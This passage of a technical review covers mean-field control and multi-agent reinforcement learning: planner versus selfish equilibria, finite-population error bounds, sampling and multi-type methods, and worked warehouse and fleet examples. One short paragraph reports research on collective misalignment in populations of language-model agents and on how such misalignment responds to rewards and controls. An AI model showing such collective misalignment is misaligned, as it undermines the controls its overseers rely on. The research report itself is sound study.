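$$\mu_{t+1}(x')=\sum_x\sum_a \mu_t(x)\,\pi(a\mid x,\mu_t)\,P(x'\mid x,a,\mu_t,\nu_t),$$

where $P$ is the probability that an agent moves from $x$ to $x'$.

Suppose 70% of a fleet of warehouse robots are in the left aisle and 30% are in the right. The planner tells each robot on the left to try to cross with probability 0.2. In an infinite fleet, exactly 14% of the robots try. Suppose also that, because of crowding, each attempt succeeds with probability 1 minus the share of the fleet attempting, which is 0.86 here. Then 12.04% of the fleet cross and 57.96% remain in the left aisle. In a fleet of ten, with seven robots on the left, there is a 21% chance that no robot tries.

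The distribution $\mu_t$ gives the representative agent's probability of being in each aisle at time $t$, so its expected reward equals the fleet's average reward. The planner looks for the policy that maximises this agent's expected discounted reward, knowing that the policy also determines $\mu$ and $\nu$.

Let $h$ be the planner's decision rule for one step, which lists the action probabilities for each local state. Write $\bar r(\mu,h)$ for the population's average reward and $\Phi(\mu,h)$ for its next distribution. The planner now faces an ordinary single-agent problem in which the state is $\mu$, the action is $h$ and nothing is random:

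$$Q(\mu,h)=\bar r(\mu,h)+\gamma\max_{h'}Q(\Phi(\mu,h),h').$$

This equation does not contain the number of agents, but both $\mu$ and $h$ are continuous, even when each agent has only a few states and actions. The value of sending a robot through the passage depends on how many others the planner sends at the same time, so a smaller Q-function that rates one agent's action at a time would not be enough. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier proof that distributions over state-action pairs are the smallest space on which dynamic programming works for this problem.

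In the infinite model, agents can follow the policy without observing the whole population, because anyone who knows $\mu_0$ and the policy can compute every later $\mu_t$ in advance. Each agent then needs only its own state and the time, unless common noise makes the distribution random.

### Planners and selfish agents

A mean-field game has the same ingredients but no planner, and its solution can be much worse for the group. Suppose drivers choose between two routes. One always costs 1, and the other costs $x$, the share of drivers using it. (The example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou.) The average cost is

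$$(1-x)\cdot 1+x\cdot x=1-x+x^2.$$

A selfish driver takes the congestible route, since its cost $x$ is never more than the fixed route's cost of 1. When everyone does this, $x=1$ and the average cost is 1, the same as if everyone took the fixed route. A planner minimising the average cost sends half the drivers each way, which lowers it to 3/4. Drivers on the fixed route then have a cost of 1 and the others 1/2, so anyone on the fixed route would gain by switching. The planner leaves them there because an extra driver on the congestible route also delays everyone already using it. With that delay included, the marginal cost of the congestible route is $2x$, which reaches 1 at $x=1/2$.

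Carmona and Laurière distinguish mean-field games from mean-field control by whether the decision-maker takes the flow of population distributions as given. In a game, the representative agent optimises against a fixed flow, and at equilibrium its best response generates that same flow. In mean-field control, the planner accounts for the policy's effect on the flow. They also list a mixed case, mean-field type games, in which competing planners each control a population.

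An algorithm can therefore use a population distribution and still solve the wrong problem for a team. At the planner's solution, the congestible route has a cost of 1/2 and the other route has a cost of 1. If Q-learning for a representative driver treats the population as fixed, it moves the driver to the congestible route. Applying this update to every driver leads to the selfish outcome.

### Why agents become nearly independent

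Real teams are finite, and their members affect one another. Suppose each of $N$ robots tosses a fair coin to go left or right. On the next step, each goes left with probability equal to the share that went left on the first. The robots' second choices are correlated because they all respond to the same random share. That share has variance $1/(4N)$, which is also the covariance between any two of the second choices. Each choice has variance $1/4$, so their correlation is $1/N$, which is 0.5 for two robots and 0.001 for a thousand.

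Probabilists call this effect propagation of chaos, where "chaos" means independence. Agents that start independent stay nearly independent because they interact only through averages, and each agent contributes only $1/N$ to an average. Their random choices largely cancel out, as independent coin tosses do, so the actual distribution stays close to the predicted $\mu_t$.

The gap between the distribution of $N$ agents and its mean-field limit depends on how it is measured. According to Carmona and Laurière, if the agents are independent and identically distributed given any common noise, the population average of any fixed bounded quantity has a typical error of order $1/\sqrt N$. The error in the whole distribution also shrinks at this rate when there are finitely many states, but with continuous states the rate generally depends on the number of dimensions and can be slower.

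### The error for a finite team

Gu and colleagues turn this argument into a bound on the team's reward. They compare $u_N^\pi$, the average discounted reward of $N$ agents that all follow policy $\pi$, with $v^\pi$, the value of the same policy in the infinite population. Both start from the same distribution. The proof assumes bounded rewards and requires that rewards, transition probabilities and policies change at a limited rate as the distributions change. Let $L_P$ and $L_\Pi$ be the limits (Lipschitz constants) for the transitions and the policies. Then, for every policy in this class,

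$$|u_N^\pi-v^\pi|\le \frac{C}{\sqrt N},$$

where $C$ does not depend on $N$ and grows with the numbers of states and actions as $\sqrt S+\sqrt A$.

The proof tracks $d_t$, the expected distance between the team's actual distribution and $\mu_t$, measured as the sum of the absolute differences over all states. Three things contribute to it at each step:

- **Random actions.** Given their states, the agents draw their actions independently. The actual action shares differ from the expected ones by at most $\sqrt{8\ln 2\cdot A/N}$ on average. The number of actions enters because a sum of $A$ absolute differences is the largest of $2^A$ signed sums, one for each choice of plus and minus signs. Each signed sum fluctuates by order $1/\sqrt N$, and the largest of $2^A$ fluctuations exceeds a typical one by a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln 2^A}$, which is proportional to $\sqrt A$.
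- **Random moves.** The same argument for the agents' next states gives an error proportional to $\sqrt{S/N}$.
- **Inherited error.** If the distribution is already off, the agents respond to the wrong $\mu$ and move with the wrong probabilities. This multiplies the existing distance by at most $L=(2L_P+1)(1+L_\Pi)$.

Together these give

$$d_{t+1}\le L\,d_t+\frac{c}{\sqrt N},\qquad c=\sqrt{8\ln 2}\,\big(2\sqrt S+L_P\sqrt A\big),$$

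with $d_0=0$. At any fixed time the distance is therefore of order $1/\sqrt N$. Rewards change at a limited rate, so the reward errors have the same order, and their discounted sum is finite if $\gamma L<1$, which is a strong condition. (The last line of the published proof omits a factor of $1+L_\Pi$, which changes $C$ but not the rate.)

The bound also shows that the planner's policy is near-optimal for a large finite team. Applying the infinite population's best policy to $N$ agents lowers its value by at most $C/\sqrt N$, and the value of the best shared policy for $N$ agents exceeds its own infinite-population value by at most $C/\sqrt N$. The planner's policy is therefore within $2C/\sqrt N$ of the best value that $N$ agents can achieve with a shared policy. A team whose members follow different policies may do better.

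In general, the constant must depend on the number of states. If $N$ agents each pick one of $S$ states uniformly at random, the expected distance from an even spread is about $0.8\sqrt{(S-1)/N}$. For 10,000 agents, that is 0.008 with two states and 0.08 with a hundred. If a team's reward falls in proportion to this distance, the team loses ten times as much with a hundred states as with two.

Many problems have much smaller errors than the bound allows. If each of $N$ drivers in the two-route example tosses a fair coin, the expected average cost is $3/4+1/(4N)$. For a hundred drivers this is 0.7525, which is 0.0025 more than for an infinite population. The error is of order $1/N$ because the cost is a smooth function of $x$, so the effects of small errors in opposite directions mostly cancel out. They don't cancel if the cost has a kink at $x=1/2$, as $|x-1/2|$ does. With that cost, the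 infinite population's average is zero, but a hundred coin-tossing drivers average about 0.04. This error shrinks as $0.4/\sqrt N$, so Gu and colleagues' rate is the best possible under their assumptions.

### Solving the planner's problem

The set of all possible distributions over the states is called the simplex. With two states it is a line segment and with three a triangle. Since a table cannot have an entry for every point on it, one option is to cover it with a grid. Gu and colleagues' algorithm, MFC-K-Q, works as follows:

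1. Choose a grid of pairs $(\mu,h)$ so that every possible pair lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of a grid point.
2. Let the population follow partly random decision rules, and record the reward and the next distribution near each grid point.
3. Repeatedly update the Q-value at each grid point with the planner's equation. If the next distribution falls between grid points, use a weighted average of the nearby values.

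In the two-aisle warehouse, the left aisle ended up with 57.96% of the robots. If the grid has points at 50% and 60%, linear interpolation would give them weights of about 0.2 and 0.8. A cruder method rounds the share to 60%.

The infinite population moves deterministically, so one visit near each grid point is enough, whereas in an ordinary random environment the learner would need repeated visits to average out the noise. Gu and colleagues prove that each round of updates reduces the remaining error by a factor of $\gamma$, and that the final Q-function is within order $\epsilon$ of the true one. A finite team adds a further error of order $1/\sqrt N$. The analysis assumes that the planner can steer the population from any distribution to near any other in a limited number of steps. In a traffic congestion problem, the algorithm outperformed existing multi-agent methods with more than 50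 agents.

The number of samples does not depend on $N$, but it grows very quickly with the number of states and actions. Five states, three actions and a grid in steps of one tenth give 1,001 possible distributions. Each state has 66 possible sets of action probabilities, so there are $66^5$, or about 1.25 billion, decision rules. The table has one entry for each pair of distribution and decision rule, so it needs over a trillion entries. Gu and colleagues give its size as order $(1/\epsilon)^{SA-1}$, so halving the grid spacing in this example multiplies the table's size by about 16,000.

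Allowing only rules that assign a single action to each state leaves $3^5=243$ rules and about 243,000 table entries, but such rules cannot split agents that are in the same state. In the two-route problem, all drivers start in the same state, so the planner could only send everyone along the same route, giving an average travel time of 1. Reducing it to 3/4 requires randomised rules.

Carmona and Laurière's mid-2026 monograph also develops Q-learning on a discretised simplex, with a cybersecurity model among its examples. It covers policy gradients too, which need no grid. In the two-route problem, the only parameter is $x$, the probability of taking the congestible route, and the gradient of the average cost is $2x-1$. Starting from $x=0.9$ with a step size of 0.25, gradient descent moves to 0.7, then 0.6, then 0.55. A selfish driver who treats the current share as fixed would instead calculate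 a gradient of $0.9-1=-0.1$ and increase $x$.

The planner can estimate the gradient without a formula for the cost by trying two nearby policies and comparing their average costs. The average cost is 1 at $x=1$ and 0.84 at $x=0.8$, so the estimated slope is $0.16/0.2=0.8$, which here equals the exact gradient at 0.9. For policies with many parameters, the usual version changes them all by small random amounts and averages over many trials. Each trial must change the whole population's policy, because changing one agent's policy while the others stay the same would measure the selfish gradient.

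Carmona and Laurière analyse policy gradients in detail for linear-quadratic problems, where each agent's next state is a linear function of its state, its action and the population averages, plus noise, and the costs are quadratic. In this case a good policy has the simple form

$$a=-K_1(x-\bar x)-K_2\bar x,$$

where $\bar x$ is the population's average state. For a swarm of drones, $K_1$ sets how strongly each drone returns towards the centre of the swarm, and $K_2$ how strongly the whole swarm moves towards its target. The number of parameters is the same for ten drones and ten thousand. The monograph covers three situations: the planner knows the model and can calculate exact gradients, has a simulator of the infinite population, or has only a simulator of $N$ agents. Its analysis uses the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which ensures that a policy with a small gradient also has a nearly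 optimal cost. Gradient descent then cannot get stuck at a poor solution. General mean-field control problems offer no such assurance.

### Learning from a sample of the team

Instead of assuming an infinite population, one can keep the real team of $N$ agents but look at only some of them. *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Karmarkar and Qu, 2024) proposes such a method, SUBSAMPLE-MFQ. The team has one global agent, such as a warehouse dispatcher, and $N$ interchangeable local agents, such as robots. The team's reward is the global agent's reward plus the average of the local agents' rewards.

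The dispatcher and the robots first learn in a simulated team of only $k$ robots, where the algorithm computes Q-values by repeated updates, each using several simulated outcomes. In the real team, the dispatcher draws $k$ robots at random at every step and acts as if they were the whole fleet. Each robot likewise samples $k-1$ others and chooses its action as if the $k$ of them were the whole fleet.

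An exact table based on counts has order $Z N^Z$ entries, where $Z$ is the number of state-action pairs for one robot, leaving out factors for the dispatcher. With two states and two actions, $Z$ is 4, so a fleet of $N = 1{,}000$ robots needs about $4\times10^{12}$ entries, while a sample of $k = 10$ robots needs about 40,000. When $Z$ is large and $k$ is small, listing each sampled robot separately needs fewer entries, on the order of $Z^k$. The algorithm uses whichever representation is smaller.

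How accurately a random sample represents a population depends mainly on the sample's size. A poll of 100 people, for example, estimates an even split with a standard error of about five percentage points, whether the population is ten thousand or ten million. Anand and colleagues accordingly prove that the learned policy's expected discounted reward is within order $1/\sqrt k$ of the optimum, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the value of $N$.

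Their proof first shows that the Q-values for $k$ and $N$ robots differ by at most a constant times the total variation distance between the sample and the fleet, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in their shares. A sampling inequality then bounds this distance, and a standard lemma adds up the resulting losses over time. Unlike Gu and colleagues, they do not need $\gamma L<1$, because robots in their model do not interact directly. A robot's next state depends only on its own state and action and on the dispatcher's state. The model would not fit the crowded passage between the aisles, because it ignores how many other robots are nearby.

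The sampling step contains a mistake. The inequality limits the error in each share, but the proof applies it to half the sum of these errors, which can be far larger. Suppose a very large fleet is spread evenly over 100 state-action pairs. For a sample of 100 robots, the formula gives a distance of at most 0.11 with 99% probability, but the true average distance is 0.37. A corrected bound still shrinks as $1/\sqrt k$, but it grows with the square root of the number of pairs, as Gu and colleagues' bound does. The published bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number.

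Even as published, the guarantee is weak for practical sample sizes. The main term is

$$\frac{\tilde r}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{N-k+1}{2Nk}\,\ln(\cdots)},$$

where $\tilde r$ is the maximum reward and the logarithm contains the numbers of states and actions, $k$ and $\gamma$. Take $\gamma=0.9$, rewards between 0 and 1, five robot states, three robot actions and five dispatcher actions. No policy can then lose more than 10 in total, but for a very large fleet the bound stays above 10 until $k$ is about 2,000. Anand and colleagues highlight the choice $k=O(\log N)$, which makes the computation grow only as a power of $\log N$. The error then shrinks as $1/\sqrt{\log N}$, so going from a million robots to a trillion reduces it by less than a third.

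They tested the method on small teams. With eight agents exploring a 6×6 grid, reward rose steadily with $k$, and sampling fewer agents than the full team reduced it only a little. In a modified Gaussian squeeze with 8 and 50 agents, reward again improved with $k$, but computation time rose steeply. This second task is poor evidence about coordination because, as the paper specifies it, the global agent has only one action and the local agents' actions do not affect anyone's next state. An action can only lower an agent's own reward, so choosing 0 is always optimal and no agent needs information about the others.

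A follow-up paper, *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling* (Anand and Karmarkar, 2026), drops the assumption that robots can sample one another. The dispatcher sees $k$ robots, and each robot sees only its own state and the dispatcher's. The paper's algorithm, ALTERNATING-MARL, improves the dispatcher's policy while the robots' shared policy stays fixed, then does the reverse. It accepts a change only if the estimated team reward rises by more than a set tolerance. Because all agents have the same objective, accepted changes cannot make the policies cycle.

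The guarantee is correspondingly weaker. The algorithm finds an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which neither the dispatcher nor the robots can gain more than order $1/\sqrt k$ by changing policy alone, but the team may be far from its optimum. The team can settle on the worse of two equilibria, as in the grid game where pointing up earned double. For example, if the dispatcher and the robots both favour a poor zone and earn nothing when they disagree, neither side gains by switching alone, so the algorithm can stop there.

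In exchange, the numbers of actions enter the algorithm's complexity only as factors, whereas the earlier method could have the robots' number of actions in the exponent. When the algorithm works with counts, its sample requirement still grows as $k^{2S+4.5}$, so with five robot states, doubling $k$ multiplies the bound by about 23,000.

Anand and Karmarkar tested this version on larger fleets. In one simulation, a dispatcher chose which of five zones to give priority, and each of 1,000 robots earned the most when it was in that zone. Across 15 random seeds for each sample size $k$ up to 50, both reward and running time generally rose with $k$. In one run with $k=35$, the dispatcher gave priority to the most crowded zone more than twice as often as with $k=1$.

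A second simulation placed 500 robots on a line in two clusters, initially split 55 to 45, and used neural networks instead of tables. Reward again rose with $k$, with smaller gains at larger sample sizes, as simple sampling predicts. At the initial split, a single sampled robot identifies the larger cluster 55% of the time, the majority in a sample of 35 does so about 73% of the time, and the majority in a sample of 75 about 83%. The dispatcher's training samples were labelled with the correct answer, which came from the full population. The experiment therefore shows how well a sample can reveal where most robots are, but gives little evidence on whether a dispatcher could discover a good strategy from rewards alone.

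Sampling suits these tasks because the reward is an average over robots. If 1% of a large fleet has broken down, a sample of 50 misses every broken robot about 60% of the time, but they make up only 1% of the weight in the average. If one stalled robot could block the whole warehouse, the dispatcher would need to find it, and a small random sample would usually miss it.

### Populations of language-model agents

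Researchers have recently applied similar models to populations of language-model agents, mostly to predict behaviour rather than to control a team. The simulators *MF-LLM* and *M²Sim* couple individual decisions with an evolving summary of the population, which in MF-LLM is a text. *Rethinking Social Simulation in Open-Population Systems* (2026) points out that both need to know in advance who is active at each step, so a good match with real data shows that they can predict what participants say, but not how many will take part. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) keeps the population finite but replaces repeated calls to the language model with a stored table of its word probabilities for every possible memory. Simulations from the table agreed closely with direct runs, which made it practical to simulate much larger populations. *Information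 Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports a pre-registered test for smooth mean-field behaviour, in which misalignment across a population would vary smoothly with the strength of rewards and controls. No tested population behaved this way, and in earlier tests with small models the population either hit the limit of the measured range or did not respond. If such populations jump from one behaviour to another, the limits on rates of change that Gu and colleagues assume would not hold for them either.

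## Populations with several kinds of agent

The guarantees for mean-field control assume exchangeable agents, and MF-Q averages the actions of all of an agent's neighbours. Neither approach suits a team whose members differ in their abilities or in how they affect the others.

Suppose a delivery company has 50 fast and 50 slow vehicles, and half the fleet is west of a river. At each step the planner tells every vehicle in the west to cross. A fast vehicle gets across with probability 0.8 and a slow one with probability 0.2. If the 50 vehicles in the west are all fast, 40 cross on average, but if they are all slow, 10 do. Both cases start from the same population distribution, with half the fleet on each side, so that distribution alone is not enough to predict the next one.

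Using the average crossing probability, 0.5, doesn't solve this. If the west starts with 25 vehicles of each type, the average gives the correct expected number of crossings for the first step, because 20 fast and 5 slow vehicles cross on average. But that leaves 5 fast and 20 slow vehicles in the west, so the expected number of crossings at the next step is 8, while the average gives 12.5.

The planner can avoid the error by recording each vehicle's type along with its location. Four shares (fast west, fast east, slow west and slow east) then describe the fleet, and in a very large fleet the shares at one step determine those at the next. The type becomes a fixed part of the state. All vehicles follow the same rules again, so they are exchangeable, but with $K$ types there are $K$ times as many states.

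### One mean action per type

Ganapathi Subramanian, Poupart and colleagues (2020), in *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to MF-Q. Their method, multi-type mean-field Q-learning (MTMFQ), sorts an agent's neighbours into $M$ types and gives the Q-function one mean action for each:

$$Q_i(s,a_i,\bar a_i^1,\dots,\bar a_i^M).$$

The learning loop otherwise stays the same.

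They illustrate the benefit with an agent that has four neighbours and chooses to spin up or down. It earns 2 for matching both its left and top neighbours, and −2 for matching both its right and bottom ones. In the first two of three rounds, the left and top neighbours spin up and the other two spin down. In the third round, all four switch direction. The agent's best choices are therefore up, up and down.

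Two of the four neighbours spin up in every round, so MF-Q receives the same mean action each time. With a learning rate of 0.1, its value for spinning up rises to 0.2 and 0.38, then falls to 0.142. The value stays positive as the cycle repeats, so the agent always spins up and earns 0.67 per round on average. MTMFQ treats the left and top neighbours as one type and the right and bottom neighbours as another. It keeps separate values for the two situations, and once it has learned both, the agent earns 2 every round.

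MF-Q's derivation writes the Q-function as an average of terms that each contain one neighbour. In MTMFQ's derivation, each term contains one neighbour of every type:

$$Q_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)=\frac1X\sum_{g=1}^{X}q_i(s,a_i,a_g^1,\dots,a_g^M).$$

Here $g$ runs over $X$ groups of neighbours, and $a_g^m$ is the action of the type-$m$ member of group $g$. If some types have fewer members, placeholder agents fill the gaps. This form can represent cases where a fast vehicle's action is useful only when a slow vehicle takes a particular action, which a sum of separate effects cannot.

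The mean actions may still lose information about the groups. Suppose each group has one fast and one slow vehicle, and its term is 1 if both go to the same site and 0 otherwise. Two sites each receive one fast and one slow vehicle. The average term is 1 if the vehicles at each site belong to the same group and 0 if they belong to different groups, but the mean actions are the same in both cases. The mean actions determine the average only when the grouping doesn't affect it, for instance when the average covers every possible pair.

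The argument that types reduce the error is based on how far each agent's action is from the mean that replaces it. The average squared distance from the overall mean is the sum of two parts: the average squared distance from each type's own mean, and the spread of the type means around the overall mean. Using a separate mean for each type removes the second part. For example, suppose half the vehicles are fast and take the motorway, while the other half are slow and take side roads. If the two actions are encoded as one-hot vectors, the average squared distance is 0.5 with one mean and zero with two.

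Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues use ordinary distances instead of squared ones and bound the error in the Q-function by $L\epsilon/2$, where $L$ limits how fast the function's gradient changes and $\epsilon$ is the average length of a group's combined deviations. The proof replaces a squared length with the length, which is invalid when the length exceeds 1. With four types, each split evenly between two actions, the combined deviation has length $\sqrt2$. The error can then reach $L$, but the formula gives $0.71L$. Using the average squared length for $\epsilon$ corrects the bound.

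The convergence theorem has a similar weakness. It bounds how far the learned values can be from those of a Nash equilibrium, under the same demanding stage-game condition as for MF-Q. But this bound is a positive constant divided by the learning rate, which the theorem also requires to shrink towards zero, so the bound grows without limit and gives no usable figure.

Using more types increases the number of combinations of action counts that an agent can encounter. With 12 neighbours of one type, each with two actions, there are 13 possible counts. With three types of four neighbours there are 125 combinations, and with 12 types there are 4,096. The agent encounters each combination less often, and a network has to generalise across more of them. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues say that using more types requires only more computation and carries no risk of overfitting, since one type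 per agent recovers the exact Q-function, but this leaves out the amount of data that learning takes.

### Testing known and inferred types

The experiments used MAgent, a simulator for large groups fighting or competing on a grid. In the first game, four teams of 72 agents fought one another. The reward for a kill was 80, 90 or 100 depending on the victim's team, so agents benefited from treating the three enemy teams differently. MTMFQ, MF-Q, MF-AC and independent Q-learning each trained for 2,000 games against copies of itself, then played 1,000 games against one another. MTMFQ won 60% of these. A second game added food to collect. MTMFQ converged after about 1,500 training games, compared with about 1,800 for the other methods, and again won most often.

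The 60% figure probably overstates MTMFQ's strength, because each method always controlled the same team, and MTMFQ's team earned the most for killing agents controlled by MF-AC, the weakest method. The types were also enemy teams, so these games show the value of telling opponents apart but provide little evidence about teammates with different abilities.

A third game did not provide the agents' types. It had two teams of 45 predators and two of 90 prey, and the methods swapped teams every 200 games to make the contest fairer. At every step, MTMFQ inferred types by clustering the agents' recent actions with K-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters, keeping each point close to the centre of its cluster. For the first 600 training games, MTMFQ did no better than the other methods, and sometimes worse. It converged after about 1,300 games, against 1,700 for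 the others, and won the most games, though fewer than when it was given the types.

Predators and prey are easy to cluster because predators mostly attack and prey mostly move. Fast and slow vehicles, however, would look alike while they were all waiting at a depot. K-means also numbers its clusters arbitrarily, so "type 1" could mean predators at one step and prey at the next. The published algorithm does not match new clusters to old ones, so implementers need to add this step.

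*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) argues that type-based methods require the types to be known in advance, which is unrealistic for data such as taxi trajectories. MTMFQ, however, requires only the number of types. The 2025 method infers reward functions from recorded behaviour and attaches a hidden variable to each population instead of to each agent, so it can distinguish between populations but not between kinds of agent within a population.

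Another approach makes the actions more comparable before averaging them. The same throttle setting can move a light vehicle quickly and a heavy one hardly at all, so an average of throttle settings means little. In *Embedded Mean Field Reinforcement Learning for Perimeter-defense Game* (2025), a network learns higher-level actions that depend less on how each agent moves, and the mean field is the average of these actions. An attention module then picks out the most relevant agents. The approach suits agents that do similar things by different means, but it is less suited to tasks where it matters which kind of agent did what, because a single average still loses that information.

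### Classes in mean-field control

Mondal, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Approximation of Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL)*, extend the $1/\sqrt N$ error bound for exchangeable agents to a population with $K$ classes. One of their examples is a ride-hailing service whose vehicles differ in capacity and whose drivers differ in range and search habits. Class $k$ has $N_k$ agents with the same reward function, dynamics and policy. The size of the error depends on how the classes affect one another, and Mondal and colleagues analyse three possibilities:

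| What agents respond to | Example | Leading factor in the error |
|---|---|---|
| Joint distribution over states and classes | Share of the whole fleet that is fast and in the west | $\frac1N\sum_k\sqrt{N_k}$ |
| Each class's own distribution | Share of the fast vehicles that are in the west | $\sum_k\frac1{\sqrt{N_k}}$ |
| Distribution of the whole population, ignoring class | Share of the fleet that is in the west | $\frac{c_1}{N}\sum_k\sqrt{N_k}+\frac{c_2}{\sqrt N}$ |

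Each factor is multiplied by $\sqrt S+\sqrt A$ and by constants. (The paper's abstract leaves out the last square root in the third factor.) Class sizes still appear in the third bound because vehicles may react differently to the same congestion.

The first two factors have a simple origin. When $N_k$ agents act at random and independently, the number in any given state typically differs from its expected value by order $\sqrt{N_k}$. The joint distribution divides this error by the size of the whole population, $N$, whereas a class's own distribution divides it by $N_k$. For 1,000 agents, the factors are:

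| Class sizes | Joint distribution | Each class's own distribution |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 500 and 500 | 0.045 | 0.089 |
| 900 and 100 | 0.040 | 0.133 |
| 990 and 10 | 0.035 | 0.348 |

As the smaller class shrinks from 100 agents to 10, the first factor falls and the second rises. Suppose the 10 agents are mobile chargers, each available with probability one half, and the other 990 are electric vans. The share of chargers available has a standard deviation of 0.158, while available chargers as a share of the whole fleet have a standard deviation of 0.0016. The smaller figure is relevant if each charger matters no more than a van, but the larger one affects every van if the vans' waiting times depend on the share of chargers available.

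A rule about a class's own distribution can be rewritten as a rule about the joint distribution, but this enlarges the constants in the bound. A change of 0.1 in the share of chargers available is a change of only 0.001 in the joint distribution, so the rewritten rule must react a hundred times as strongly. Mondal and colleagues find that bounds translated between the two forms are generally loose, so they prove a separate bound for each form.

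All three bounds also need a condition like $\gamma L<1$ in the bound for exchangeable agents. When agents respond to each class's own distribution, this condition becomes stricter with more classes. Even if the policies ignore the distributions altogether, the theorem needs, with $L_P$ again the Lipschitz constant for the transitions,

$$\gamma(1+2KL_P)<1.$$

At $\gamma=0.9$, $L_P$ must be below 0.028 for two classes and below 0.0056 for ten.

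If the classes are equal in size, $N_k=N/K$ and the first factor becomes

$$\frac1N\cdot K\sqrt{\frac NK}=\sqrt{\frac KN}.$$

For 1,000 agents in ten classes, the first factor is 0.1. The second is $K$ times as large, so it is 1. When every agent is its own class, $K=N$ and the first factor is also 1, whatever the size of the population, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Mondal and colleagues warn that mean-field control may be a poor approximation for very heterogeneous populations.

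However, the bound can be too pessimistic. Suppose each of 1,000 vehicles has its own probability of being on a bridge. These probabilities never closely match the vehicles' actual positions, because each vehicle is either on the bridge or not. But if the vehicles act independently, the share on the bridge has a standard deviation of at most 0.016. If vehicles affect one another only through congestion on the bridge, a planner who knows all the probabilities can predict that congestion, even though no two vehicles are alike.

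More classes raise this bound, although more types lower the approximation error in MTMFQ because it uses the neighbours' observed actions, and finer types preserve more of that information. Mean-field control replaces the actual numbers with predicted ones, which are harder to predict for small classes.

Mondal and colleagues find a policy using natural policy gradient, which adjusts each step for how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities. The algorithm simulates one representative agent per class alongside the population distribution, so with two classes and 1,000 agents, each sample takes about 1/500 of the work of simulating every agent. The number of samples grows as the inverse cube of the target error, so halving the error takes eight times as many samples. Some error also remains, depending on how well the chosen family of policies can represent a good one.

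Their comparison covers only policies that all members of a class share. In *Mean-Field Systems with Heterogeneous Subteams*, Braun, Sanjari and colleagues (2026) study whether this restriction lowers the value a planner can achieve. They compare it with the best value available to a planner who knows every agent's full history and may give each agent different instructions. For a fixed number of classes, they prove that one policy per class can approach this value as the populations grow, with each agent using only its own state and the distribution of every class. The result holds in the limit and gives no convergence rate, so it can't be used to determine how large the classes must be.

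### Choosing the classes

Speeds in a real fleet vary continuously, so the modeller must choose where to draw the boundaries between classes. Cont and Hu (2025), in *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*, study this choice for competing agents. They allow any division into groups, even if the members of a group differ. They separate the error due to the finite size of the groups, which larger groups generally reduce, from the error due to treating different agents as identical, which more uniform groups reduce.

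A rough calculation shows the trade-off for a team. Suppose the speeds of 1,000 vehicles are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The planner divides the fleet into $K$ equal groups by speed and gives every vehicle the middle speed of its group. The average error in speed is $1/(4K)$. Adding the finite-population factor $\sqrt{K/N}$, with equal weight, gives

$$\frac1{4K}+\sqrt{\frac KN}.$$

The total is 0.28 with one group, 0.12 with six and 0.23 with fifty. Six groups give the lowest total here, and for a million vehicles the best number would be about 63. The right weights depend on the task, but with any fixed weights the best number of groups grows much more slowly than the fleet.

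Cont and Hu treat the choice of groups as an optimisation problem and show that, for large populations, it is closely related to K-means clustering on the parameters of the agents' rewards and dynamics. Fast and slow vehicles waiting at the same depot would therefore stay in different groups, which MTMFQ cannot ensure because it clusters agents by their recent actions. However, the planner has to know or estimate the reward and dynamics parameters. Their guarantee limits how much an average player could gain by changing strategy, so it does not directly limit the reward a team loses.

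If the agents' types are drawn at random, a finite fleet may also contain more slow vehicles than expected. *Steady-State Approximation Error of Heterogeneous Mean-Field Models* (2026) examines the long-run behaviour of such populations when no planner controls them. An earlier result for identical agents mainly required the mean-field dynamics to return to equilibrium exponentially fast. When agents differ, the analysis also requires limits on how much the dynamics vary between types and on how far the equilibrium shifts when the mix of types changes. Without these limits, a fleet that is stable with 50% slow vehicles could settle into a quite different traffic pattern at 51%.

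### A continuous range of types

*Non-Exchangeable Mean Field Markov Decision Processes with common noise* (Mekkaoui and Pham, 2026) gives each agent a label between 0 and 1 instead of dividing agents into classes. In the fleet, the label could be a vehicle's rank by speed. The planner's state is then a joint distribution over labels and agent states, in which the share of agents at each label never changes. The infinite-population problem again reduces to a single-agent problem.

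Let $V_N$ be the best value that $N$ agents can achieve and $\hat V$ the best value in the infinite population. Mekkaoui and Pham prove that

$$|V_N-\hat V|\le C\big(M_N^{\kappa}+\varepsilon_N^f+(\varepsilon_N^F)^{\kappa}\big).$$

$M_N$ is the typical distance between a sample of $N$ agents and the distribution it comes from. The exponent $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, reflects how smoothly the value changes with the distribution. The other two terms measure how far the rewards and dynamics of the finite team differ from those of the infinite one. In the benchmark $V_N$, every agent can have its own control and full information about the team, so the bound is not limited to shared policies. Mekkaoui and Pham also convert a near-optimal policy for the infinite population into one for $N$ agents, with an additional loss of the same order.

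Mekkaoui and Pham's bound can shrink even though every agent has its own label, because it uses the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that agents must move to turn one distribution into the other. Replacing a vehicle with one of almost the same speed barely changes this distance, whereas in Mondal and colleagues' analysis a vehicle in the wrong class counts as a full error, however similar the classes are. The approach depends on agents with nearby labels having similar effects, and the label adds a dimension to the distribution, which can slow convergence.

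Learning is harder in this setting because the value function takes a family of distributions as input, one for each label. *Learning operators on labelled conditional distributions with applications to mean field control* (2026) develops methods for learning such functions and applies them to continuous-time control. One method works backwards from the final time, finding the value at each time from the value just after it.

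### A few influential agents

Classes and labels help little when a single agent affects everyone. Suppose 999 drones collect packages for one truck, which forms its own class, and the drones respond to the truck's location. The class-by-class factor is then $1/\sqrt{999}+1/\sqrt1$, or about 1.03, because the location of a single truck does not average out.

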